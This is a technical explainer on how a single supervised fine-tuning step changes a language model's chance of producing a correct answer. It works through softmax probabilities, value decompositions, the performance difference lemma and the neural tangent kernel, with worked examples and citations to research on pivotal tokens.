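# How one supervised training step changes the probability that a language model answers correctly

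## What one training step does, and what counts as a correct answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. It writes by adding one of those pieces to the text, then repeating the process on the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the stages in which developers train such a model: pretraining on an enormous body of text, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts paired with good responses, then further training on human preferences.

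Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) consists of many small steps. In its simplest form, a step takes one prompt with one response and adjusts the model to make that response more probable. This reference covers how that step changes the model's chance of answering correctly, on the same prompt and on others. Most questions have many correct answers and the step uses only one of them, so it doesn't follow from the definitions that training on a correct answer makes correct answers more likely.

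### Tokens and their probabilities

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The prompt is the text that the user supplies, and the completion is the tokens that come after it. A prefix is the prompt plus any completion tokens produced so far.

For a given prefix, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

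probability of token i = e^(logit of i) / (sum of e^(logit of j) over all tokens j)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for", using a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, one can rise only if at least one other falls. Raising the logit of "that" by 1 increases its probability from 0.08 to 0.19 and lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.39.

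To write, the program has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about 8 times in 100. Many systems divide the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax; a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and makes the output more predictable. From here on, we assume sampling from the unmodified probabilities.

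The probability of a whole completion is a product, with one factor per token. In the notation that Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use, with x for the prompt, y for the completion and y₁, y₂, … for its tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where π is the model's probability and the bar means "given". Take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Suppose the model gives "Charles" 0.8, then "Darwin" 0.9 once "Charles" is there, then 0.95 to the special token that ends the answer. The completion has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Such products shrink quickly: a completion of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has only a 13% chance of appearing word for word. For this reason it is easier to work with logarithms (natural ones throughout), which turn the product into a sum.

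### The training step

In SFT the completion comes from a dataset, and at every position the model predicts the next token from the dataset's earlier tokens rather than its own. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training completion is "Charles Darwin", but the model currently gives "Alfred" the highest probability as the first token. When generating its own text, it might well produce "Alfred" and continue with "Russel Wallace". In training, the program puts "Charles" into the prefix and computes the probability of "Darwin" after it.

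Teacher forcing makes training efficient because one pass over the completion yields the predictions at every position, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. But the model conditions on the dataset's tokens during training, whereas in use it conditions on tokens it generated itself, as Ren notes in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). An SFT step therefore acts directly on the prefixes of the dataset's completion, including prefixes that the model would almost never write.

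The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …] = −log π(y | x)

If the next word in the training text is "all", which has probability 0.44, that position adds 0.82 to the loss. If the next word is "that", which has probability 0.08, the position adds 2.53. The prompt's tokens usually add nothing. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which a mask removes the system and user tokens so that only the response contributes to the gradient.

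A gradient needs a word of explanation. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of numbers (often billions) that training adjusts; θ stands for the whole list. The gradient of some quantity, written ∇, has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the quantity changes as that parameter goes up. The training step moves every parameter in proportion to its entry:

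θ(new) = θ(old) + η ∇ log π(y | x)

A training step adds η times the gradient of the log-probability to the parameters, where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Textbooks often write this equivalently as subtracting η times the gradient of the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this step for a single token. For a longer completion, the gradients for its tokens add up. This is a simplified case, since most real training runs use batches of examples and more elaborate update rules.

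Conventions differ on whether to sum the loss over tokens, as Ren does for SFT, or to average it, as Jurafsky and Martin do for pretraining. With one training example the choice only rescales the learning rate. For a completion of 50 tokens, a step on the averaged loss with learning rate η is identical to a step on the summed loss with learning rate η/50. (In a batch of completions of different lengths it would also shift their relative weight.)

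### Predicting the effect of a small step

The main tool from here on is the first-order expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance. At w = 3, the slope of w² is 6, so the first-order change from raising w by 0.01 is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The true increase is 0.0601. The error of 0.0001 is the square of the step, so the approximation is accurate for small steps and poor for large ones. If w rises by 1, the first-order change is 6, but the true increase is 7.

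The same reasoning works with billions of parameters. For any smooth quantity f, multiply each entry of its gradient by the change in that parameter and add up the results, an operation called the inner product. Since the SFT step sets the parameter changes,

change in f ≈ η × (inner product of ∇f and ∇ log π(y | x))

The error in this first-order approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate η. Ren argues that the first-order term dominates for a single step at a small learning rate, provided the gradients stay bounded.

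If f is the log-probability of the training completion itself, the two gradients are the same and their inner product is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. To first order, an SFT step therefore never lowers the probability of the completion it trains on. For any other f, the inner product may be positive or negative. The probability of another completion, or the total probability of answering correctly, may therefore rise or fall depending on the kernel, the matrix of inner products that determines how an update at one prefix affects the logits at another.

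### The set of correct completions

A question can have a huge number of correct answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gold-medal solutions to a mathematical olympiad problem, which can all be fully correct yet differ in approach, detail, wording, spacing and punctuation. An SFT dataset typically contains only one of them.

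The success probability J is the total probability of that set:

J = sum of π(y | x) over all correct completions y

Equivalently, J is the chance that one sampled completion is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "pass rate", and *RL2ML* (2026) calls it the "single-sample success probability". Huang and colleagues use "alignment score" for the average of J over many prompts, and they apply it to any set of acceptable completions, such as safe ones.

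J depends on the rule for marking a completion correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* counts a completion as correct if its extracted final answer, such as a boxed number at the end, is equivalent to the right one, even if the reasoning is unsound. In Joshi and colleagues' olympiad example, the entire text must be correct. The same model has a different J under each rule, and a training step could raise one and lower the other.

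Researchers can rarely list all the correct completions, so they estimate J by sampling. Huang and colleagues draw completions, use a judge model to classify each one as correct or incorrect, and take the fraction classified as correct. This method is too imprecise to detect small changes from one training step without many samples. When J is near 0.5, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.05, and detecting a change of 0.001 would take roughly a million samples.

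### Three quantities that are easy to mistake for J

The completion in the training data, the reference completion, is one member of the correct set, so its probability is at most J and usually far smaller. SFT raises the probability of the reference, but the user normally wants any correct answer. Joshi and colleagues show that this difference also matters for learning. Maximising the likelihood of demonstrations works well if the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers belongs to a small known class. They prove that it can fail if we can assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a small class, and they give another method that succeeds in that case. Their theorems are about learning from whole datasets and don't directly describe a single training step.

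Training curves usually plot the average log-likelihood with its sign flipped, as the loss. Averaging over tokens can hide an error that makes the whole answer wrong. If a 1,000-token answer has to be exactly right, and the model gives 999 of the tokens probability 0.999 and the remaining one 0.001, the average loss is about 0.008, which looks close to perfect, but the chance of producing the answer is about 0.04%. Averaging over prompts causes a different distortion, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so one prompt can dominate the average. A model that gives the right answer probability 0.99 on nine prompts and 0.0001 on a tenth has a mean success probability of 0.89 and an average loss of 0.93. A model that gives it probability 0.5 on all ten has a lower loss, 0.69, but a mean success probability of only 0.5.

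Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, found this kind of reversal. They trained a model to say whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. Across these copies, lower loss went with higher accuracy on new strings of the same lengths (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss). Their accuracy measure is based on the model's predicted answer and is not J, but the result shows the same problem with the average loss.

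Many benchmarks score a model on whether its single most likely answer is correct. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how this score is calculated on multiple-choice tests. The NLL of the correct choice is converted into a probability, which is rescaled against the other available choices, and the model scores 1 if the correct choice ranks first and 0 otherwise. These steps make the scores harder to predict. On one science benchmark, about 90% of questions had log-likelihoods that correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the computing power used in training. After the rescaling, only about 40% of questions showed a correlation that strong, and converting the result to 1 or 0 weakened the link further.

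The all-or-nothing score can be zero even when J is high. If a wrong answer has probability 0.10 and ninety correct wordings have probability 0.01 each, the most likely completion is wrong although J is 0.90. The score is also useless for a first-order analysis because almost every small step leaves it unchanged and the rest make it jump, while J changes smoothly with the parameters.

### The running example

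This report uses one small example throughout. The answer is a single token, so the only prefix is the prompt, and J is a sum of token probabilities. Two answers, A and B, are correct. For example, A could be the numeral "12" and B the word "twelve".

| Answer | Correct? | Probability before the step |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.60 |
| B | yes | 0.01 |
| 39 other answers | no | 0.01 each |

J is 0.61 before the training step. The training example is the prompt with B as its completion. B is a correct answer, but the model would rarely give it. In the simplest case, where a push on one token's logit moves only that logit, one SFT step on B lowers J.

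## From token probabilities to the chance of a correct answer

### The probability of one completion

Because a completion's probability is a product, raising one token's probability by 1% raises the whole product by 1%. When several tokens change a little at once, their percentage changes approximately add up:

relative change in π(y | x) ≈ sum over tokens of (change in the token's probability) / (its old probability)

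A completion of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of 0.366. Raising each token's probability to 0.995 raises the completion's to 0.606. Each token's probability rises by only about 0.5%, so adding the 100 gains gives about 50%. The true increase is 65%, because the gains compound. Logarithms remove the discrepancy because the completion's log-probability rises by the sum of the rises for its tokens. That sum is 0.504, and e^0.504 is about 1.655, an increase of about 65%.

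Because the formula divides by the old probability, a fixed increase in one token's probability raises the completion's probability most when that token is the least likely one. For example, a completion of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.09. Adding 0.01 to the likelier token's probability raises the product to 0.091, while adding it to the other's raises the product to 0.099.

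This is enough to follow one completion, but the success probability J includes all correct completions. Raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens, some of which may also lead to correct answers. For example, if the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, making "Charles" more likely as the first token leaves less probability for "Darwin", which would also begin a correct answer.

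### Adding up all the correct completions

Two quantities keep track of this. V(h) is the chance that the model ends with a correct completion if it continues from prefix h by sampling. Q(h, i) is the same chance once token i follows h. Since the model picks token i with probability π(i | h), V is the average of Q:

V(h) = sum over tokens i of π(i | h) × Q(h, i)

At the prompt, V equals J. After a finished completion, V is 1 if the completion is correct and 0 if it is not. In the running example, V at the prompt is 0.61, and Q is 1 for A and B and 0 for the 39 wrong answers. The letters come from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding good outcomes. Here the reward is 1 for a correct completion and 0 otherwise.

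J is a sum of products of token probabilities, with one product for each correct completion. If every token probability changes slightly, the change in each product is, to first order, a sum with one term per position. Each term is the change in probability at that position multiplied by the old probabilities at all the other positions.

Next, collect the terms from all the correct completions in which the change belongs to token i after prefix h. They all have the same factors before the change, and the product of those factors is the probability P(h) that the model writes h in the first place. The factors after the change vary from one completion to another. Summed over all the correct endings, they give the chance of ending correctly once i follows h, which is Q(h, i). Therefore

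change in J ≈ sum over prefixes h of P(h) × [sum over tokens i of Q(h, i) × Δπ(i | h)]

where Δπ(i | h) is the change in the token's probability. Huang and colleagues prove this as a lemma, with an extra average over prompts.

The weight P(h) matters a great deal for SFT, because SFT acts directly on the prefixes of one training completion. If the model gives each token of that completion a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the first 50 tokens exactly only 0.5% of the time, so a change confined to that one prefix has almost no effect on J. Huang and colleagues note that earlier tokens typically carry larger weights, and they connect this with the finding that alignment training mostly affects a model's first few tokens. However, a change that affects all the late prefixes in the same way can matter as much as an early change, because the weights of all prefixes of a given length add up to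 the probability that the completion reaches that length.

### From probabilities to logits

The changes Δπ after a prefix sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every Q doesn't change the inner sum. The natural number to subtract is V, and the difference Q − V is the token's advantage. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, describes the advantage as how much the token changes the probability of eventual success.

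Training moves the logits, and the softmax turns their changes into changes in probability. To first order, a token's probability changes by

Δπ(i) ≈ π(i) × (Δz(i) − average of Δz)

where Δz(i) is the change in the token's logit and the average weights each token by its probability. Substituting this into the inner sum gives

inner sum ≈ sum over i of π(i) × (Q(i) − V) × (Δz(i) − average of Δz)

This is the covariance between Q and the logit change, for a token drawn from the model's distribution. It is positive if tokens with above-average Q tend to get above-average logit changes.

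Because each token counts in proportion to its probability, the same push can have very different effects on two equally correct tokens. In the running example, raising only A's logit by 0.1 increases J by about 0.023. Raising only B's logit by 0.1 increases J by about 0.0004. (An SFT step moves all the logits at the prefix, so its effect on J combines many such terms.)

Huang and colleagues rewrite the covariance in a form that separates two things: how uncertain the outcome is, and how much the next token has to do with it. Imagine sampling a great many continuations from the same prefix and sorting them into correct and incorrect ones. Let π⁺(i) be the share of the correct continuations that start with token i, and π⁻(i) the share of the incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule,

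π⁺(i) = π(i) × Q(i) / V

π⁻(i) = π(i) × (1 − Q(i)) / (1 − V)

Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by V(1 − V) leaves π(i) × (Q(i) − V), which is the weight that each logit change has in the covariance. The contribution of a prefix is therefore

P(h) × V(1 − V) × [sum over i of (π⁺(i) − π⁻(i)) × Δz(i)]

Suppose the model must choose between two tokens, a and b, each with probability 0.5. It answers correctly with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, so V is 0.5. Token a starts 90% of the correct continuations and 10% of the incorrect ones, so the contrast π⁺ − π⁻ is 0.8 for a and −0.8 for b. Since V(1 − V) is 0.25, raising the logit of a by 0.2 increases V by about 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. Huang and colleagues later split this expression into a "rebound" and a "driving" force for SFT.

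Prefixes whose outcome is already certain drop out because of the factor V(1 − V). When V is 1 (always correct) or 0 (always wrong), every token the model might pick leads to the same outcome, so shifting probability among them changes nothing. The factor is largest, at 0.25, when V is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when V is 0.99. V is usually close to 1 once a model has worked out the right number and only has to write the closing sentence, so its choice of words there can change a lot without much effect on J.

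On hard prompts, the factor V(1 − V) can make progress hard to see. If V is 0.001, the absolute change in V is tiny whatever the contrast is. The relative change can still be large, because it equals (1 − V) times the contrast term. If V starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per step, it will look flat on a graph for many steps.

The next token can matter very little even when the outcome is uncertain. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on grade-school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives most of the probability to one opening token, but its answers are correct about equally often whichever of the 20 most probable tokens they start with. Because Q is nearly the same for all of these openings, large shifts of probability among them would hardly change J, at least as long as the model continues from each of them as well as it did before.

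### A two-step example

The choice between a and b also shows what the first-order formula leaves out. Suppose a training step raises the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.55 and also raises the model's chance of answering correctly after b from 0.1 to 0.15.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probability of b | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Success after a | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success after b | 0.10 | 0.15 |
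| J | 0.50 | 0.5625 |

At the prompt, the formula multiplies each change in probability by the old Q and sums the results, which gives 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.04. After b, it multiplies the gain of 0.05 by 0.5, the old chance of reaching b, which gives 0.025. The first-order prediction is 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.565. The exact value is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.5625.

The formula omits the product of the two changes at b, (−0.05) × 0.05 = −0.0025. The model got better at continuing from b but now reaches b less often, so the improvement adds slightly less to the chance of a correct answer than the formula gives.

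Such cross terms can also be positive. In the 100-token completion at the start of this section, every token gained probability, and each gain increased the effect of the others on the completion's probability. Each pair of tokens adds almost nothing, but the 4,950 pairs together account for most of the difference between the predicted gain of 50% and the true gain of 65%.

### The exact formula

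An exact version exists, the performance difference lemma. It is usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists that paper among the first to state it, in a setting where later rewards count for less. For language models the lemma reads

J(new) − J(old) = sum over h of P_new(h) × [sum over i of Q_old(h, i) × (π_new(i | h) − π_old(i | h))]

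This formula is exact, however large the change. It differs from the first-order formula only in using P_new instead of P_old, so each prefix is weighted by the chance that the *new* model reaches it. The values of Q still come from the old model. In the example, the contribution at the prompt is again 0.04. The contribution after b is now 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225, and the total of 0.0625 is exactly right.

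*EPIC* (2026) and *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) both give short proofs for text that a model writes token by token. The proof in *EPIC* goes roughly like this. The new model writes a completion, and we record the old model's V at every prefix. The list starts at J(old) and ends at 1 if the completion is correct and 0 if it isn't. The changes between successive entries add up to the last entry minus the first, because everything in between cancels. Over many completions the last entry averages J(new), so the changes add up on average to J(new) − J(old). At any prefix, the average change is the new model's average of Q_old, minus V_old, which equals the bracket in the formula.

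*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) splits the exact change into two parts. The first part is the first-order formula above, which uses the old model's probabilities of reaching each prefix. The second is a remainder caused by the change in those probabilities, here (0.45 − 0.5) × 0.05 = −0.0025. The remainder is small if the new model reaches each prefix about as often as the old one did. Starting from logit changes instead of probability changes adds another small error, because the softmax is nonlinear.

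### How many tokens matter

According to the decomposition, a prefix can contribute much to J only if the model reaches it fairly often, the final answer could still be right or wrong, and the choice of next token affects the chance that it is right.

Many tokens can barely change the chance of success because the model was almost certain to write them. V is an average of Q weighted by token probability, so if a token has probability p, the other tokens have a total weight of 1 − p. V and the token's own Q can therefore differ by at most 1 − p. For example, a token that the model was 99.8% sure to write can change the chance of success by at most 0.002.

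Tokens like this are very common in long written solutions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at over a million positions as the model Qwen3-8B worked through competition mathematics. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. At just over half of the positions, entropy was below 0.01, so the top token had a probability above 0.998.

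Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with updates only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. Compared with updating at every position, this worked about as well for the 8-billion-parameter model and better for a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 11 percentage points higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Updating only at the other 80% worked badly. These results fit the decomposition, though only indirectly, because entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, not whether the choice affects the answer.

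That requires estimating V itself, by sampling many continuations from each prefix and counting how many end correctly. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives such estimates for GPT-4o's solution to a mathematics problem that the model initially had a 0.31 chance of solving. Microsoft researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token and called a token "pivotal" if it sharply changed the chance of success, here by at least 0.2. The word "negative", which the model had given a probability of 0.31, made success likely. A later "(a", with a probability of 0.12, put the solution at risk again. Many other tokens were less likely than "negative" but were not pivotal.

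The Phi-4 Technical Report adds that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model chooses between two valid ways of clearing fractions from an equation, one of which it carries out more reliably. The search for pivotal tokens covered only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, since such tokens are rare on very easy and very hard questions, as the factor V(1 − V) suggests. The report also describes a problem with training on whole solutions. The GPT-4o solution would count as a good example, so preference training on it would also reinforce "(a", and strongly, because that token was unlikely. SFT on the same text would also raise the probability of "(a".

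In some tasks, a single wrong token makes the final answer wrong. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes small models doing arithmetic with longer numbers than they saw in pretraining. An error at certain "critical tokens", where the model has to process the extra digit, always led to a wrong final answer, so Q for the wrong digit is close to zero.

Longer reasoning is less clear-cut. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that V rises on average along correct solutions, because these pass more often through tokens with high Q. In the example with a and b, V starts at 0.5 and averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the first token of a correct continuation. When they tracked V along correct solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, individual solutions were much more erratic. Depending on the model, V climbed steadily in only 15% to 45% of them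 and rose sharply within a short stretch in 36% to 62%. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps.

### Real jumps and sampling noise

Sampling noise in these estimates can make tokens look decisive when they aren't. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the distribution over final answers changes along a solution to a multiple-choice question. With 20 samples per branch, the estimates jumped throughout the solution. With hundreds of samples, most of the jumps disappeared, leaving long stretches where the distribution was nearly constant or drifted slowly, and sudden changes at a few "forking points". The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected for independent samples.

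*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search so far for tokens at which V, the chance of a correct answer, drops sharply. They estimated V after every token in 1,610 mathematics solutions from seven models, using 64 continuations for each estimate. A "cliff token" is one where the estimate falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise, which in practice means a drop of at least 0.18. They found 709 cliff tokens, in 358 of the solutions.

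Many of these drops are probably not real. Ko and colleagues class between 9% and 48% of each model's cliff tokens as "deterministic", meaning that the model had a more than 99% chance of writing them. By the bound above, such a token can lower V by at most 0.01, so nearly all of the apparent drop must come from error in the estimates. If the true V stays at 0.5, chance alone produces a drop large enough to count as a cliff about 3 times per 1,000 tokens, and solutions often run to hundreds of tokens.

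Other drops are too large to dismiss. Eighty cliff tokens remain under a stricter threshold that requires V to fall by at least 0.5. Ko and colleagues also took wrong solutions that contained a cliff token and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were much closer, at 38% and 36%, but they came from only four solutions.

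A solution can also recover after V falls. About a third of the solutions with a cliff token still ended correctly. In one, the estimate of V fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

The decomposition depends on how Q differs between possible next tokens at the same prefix. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. They picked 500 prefixes from a small reasoning model's solutions, all at positions in the top 5% for entropy, and sampled 128 continuations after every next token with a probability of at least 0.01. The gap in Q between the best and worst tokens averaged 7.3 percentage points and exceeded about 14 points in a tenth of the cases.

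Even these modest gaps are probably overestimates. With about five tokens per prefix, sampling noise alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points if every token had the same Q of 0.85. Some of the differences are real, since Yang and colleagues could use the model's internal activations to predict the ranking better than chance on held-out problems. But most choices between plausible next tokens seem to make little difference to the final answer, even where the model's next-token predictions are least certain.

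Small differences can still add up over a long solution. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The team had the original model write solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. For one version of the training, replacing about 4% of the tokens (38 per solution) raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. Putting the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions, at 5% of positions, removed the whole gain. For a stronger version that reached 44%, the team had to replace about 8% of the tokens, which is still a small share but amounts to 280 per solution.

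The Qwen team found that SFT on the same base model caused large shifts at many more positions throughout the response than reinforcement learning did. If Q is as flat at most prefixes as these measurements suggest, many of those shifts have little direct effect on whether the answer is correct.

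## How an update on one example reaches another

The formulas for J take the changes in the logits as given. In a real model, those changes all come from one shared set of parameters, so a step on one completion also moves the logits after other prefixes, including the prefixes of other correct answers. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived a formula that splits this effect into three factors. It links a training example (the prompt and completion used in the step) to an observed example, whose probability we measure after the step.

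### The chain rule, step by step

We start with single-token completions. The training prefix is u, its training token is y, and the observed prefix is o. The vocabulary has n tokens and the model has d parameters.

The training step adds η times the gradient of log π(y | u) to the parameters. The parameters affect this log-probability only through the n logits at u, so by the chain rule the gradient is the product of the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logits and the derivative of the logits with respect to the parameters.

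From the definition of the softmax,

log π(y | u) = z(y) − log (sum of e^z(j) over all tokens j)

Raising the logit of token i slightly increases the last term at the rate π(i | u). If i is the training token, it also increases the first term at the rate 1. The derivative is therefore 1 − π(y | u) for the training token and −π(i | u) for every other token. These n numbers form the residual:

r(u) = (one-hot vector of y) − π(· | u)

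The one-hot vector has a 1 for the training token and 0 everywhere else. The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so training on "all" gives a residual of 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 for "all", and −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08 for "the", "your" and "that".

Now let D(u) be the n × d table whose row i is the gradient of logit i at u. The gradient of the log-probability adds up these rows, each multiplied by its entry in the residual. In matrix notation, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, the parameters change by

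Δθ = η D(u)ᵀ r(u)

The same kind of table at the observed prefix, D(o), converts a small parameter change into logit changes there:

Δz(o) ≈ D(o) Δθ = η D(o) D(u)ᵀ r(u)

The product K(o, u) = D(o) D(u)ᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or kernel for short. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of logit i at o and the gradient of logit j at u.

The softmax at o is the last link. As before, it subtracts the probability-weighted average from each logit change, which gives the change in log-probability. The matrix C(o) = I − 1πᵀ performs this subtraction. Here I is the identity matrix, and every row of 1πᵀ is a copy of the probabilities at o. Putting the pieces together,

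Δ log π(· | o) ≈ η C(o) K(o, u) r(u)

| Factor | Size | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, r(u) | n × 1 | training token and the probabilities at u | pushes the logits at the training prefix |
| Kernel, K(o, u) | n × n | both prefixes and the trained parameters | turns that push into logit changes at the observed prefix |
| Centring matrix, C(o) | n × n | the probabilities at o | subtracts the average logit change |

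Ren and Sutherland use the opposite sign for the residual, predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector, and put a minus sign in front of the formula. The two minus signs cancel. With the convention used here, a positive entry in the residual always means an upward push. (The appendix of their paper also prints the entries of the centring matrix transposed; Ren's thesis has them the right way round.)

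### What each factor does

The residual has one positive entry, for the training token, and its entries sum to zero. If the model already gives the training token a probability near 1, every entry is close to zero. The step then barely changes the model's predictions at any prefix unless the kernel is very large.

The kernel acts as a measure of similarity computed from the model's own gradients. In Ren and Sutherland's warm-up experiment with handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" on a similar-looking image of a 9. Kernel entries can also be negative, in which case an upward push at one prefix lowers a logit at another.

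The centring matrix removes any change shared by all the logits at the observed prefix, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token's log-probability can therefore rise even when its logit falls, provided the other logits fall by more on average.

### From single tokens to whole completions

Suppose the training completion has L tokens and the observed completion has M. Let u₁, u₂, … be the prefixes just before each training token, and o₁, o₂, … the prefixes just before each observed token. Then, for each observed position m,

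Δ log π(· | oₘ) ≈ η C(oₘ) × [sum over training positions l of K(oₘ, uₗ) r(uₗ)]

The update from each training token affects the model's prediction of every observed token, because all the predictions use the same parameters. If the training completion and the observed completion each have 200 tokens, there are 40,000 pairs of training and observed tokens.

This simple sum depends on teacher forcing, in which the dataset fixes every prefix in advance. The loss is then a sum of one-token losses, and their gradients add. If the model instead generated its own text during the step, the prefixes would be random, and their probabilities would change with the parameters. We also use teacher forcing to score the observed completion, so its tokens are fixed too.

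The formula also needs the causal mask, which hides later tokens. Without it, the logits at position l could depend on the token that the model has to predict there. They would no longer be next-token predictions, and the product of the resulting probabilities would not be the probability of the completion. Ren and Sutherland use the mask to treat the prompt and completion as one long input, with one column of logits per position.

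The full kernel for two completions has n × n × M × L entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 200 tokens per completion, that is 10¹⁴ entries, each an inner product over all the parameters. But predicting the change in one completion's probability doesn't require computing them.

### The inner product of two gradients

Usually we want the log-probability of one particular observed token, so we need only one row of the centring matrix. That row is the token's one-hot vector minus the probabilities at o. This is exactly the residual that the observed token would have if we trained on it, so

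Δ log π(observed token | o) ≈ η r(o)ᵀ K(o, u) r(u)

Since K(o, u) is D(o) D(u)ᵀ, the right-hand side is η times the inner product of D(o)ᵀ r(o) and D(u)ᵀ r(u). These are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Adding up over all the tokens in both completions gives

Δ log π(observed completion) ≈ η × (g_o · g_u)

where g_o and g_u are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the whole observed and training completions. This is the general first-order formula for any smooth quantity, applied to a log-probability. The program can compute each gradient in one backward pass, so the prediction is cheap. The three-factor form is useful for explaining why the inner product is positive or negative.

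To first order, a step on completion u changes the log-probability of completion o by as much as a step on o would change that of u, because an inner product doesn't depend on the order of its two vectors. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves this for single target tokens, and the sum above extends it to completions of any length.

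In the running example (A at 0.60, B at 0.01), with the identity kernel and η = 0.1, training on B lowers the log-probability of A by about 0.025, and training on A lowers the log-probability of B by the same amount. The probability of A falls by about 0.015 in the first case, but the probability of B falls by only about 0.00025 in the second, because the same relative change applies to a much smaller number.

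The symmetry requires plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each parameter separately, and its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. If two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2), the inner product is 1, so under plain gradient descent a step on either example raises the other's log-probability by η. If the optimiser uses only the signs, a step on the first example moves the parameters by η(1, 1) and lowers the second's log-probability by η, while a step on the second moves them by η(1, −1) and raises the first's by 2η.

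Averaging the loss over tokens also breaks the symmetry when the completions differ in length. It divides the gradient of a 50-token training completion by 50 and that of a 5-token one by 5. Training on the short completion therefore changes the long one's total log-probability ten times as much as training on the long one changes the short one's.

Symmetry gives another way to look at the success probability J. Since J is the sum of the probabilities of the correct completions,

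ΔJ ≈ η × sum over correct completions c of π(c | x) × (g_c · g_u)

Dividing this by J gives the average of η(g_c · g_u) over correct completions sampled from the model. The dot product is symmetric, so each term is also the change in the log-probability of u after a step on c. A step on u therefore raises J, to first order, exactly when training on the model's own correct answers would on average make u more likely. In the running example, the model's correct answers are nearly always A, and training on A makes B less likely, so a step on B lowers J.

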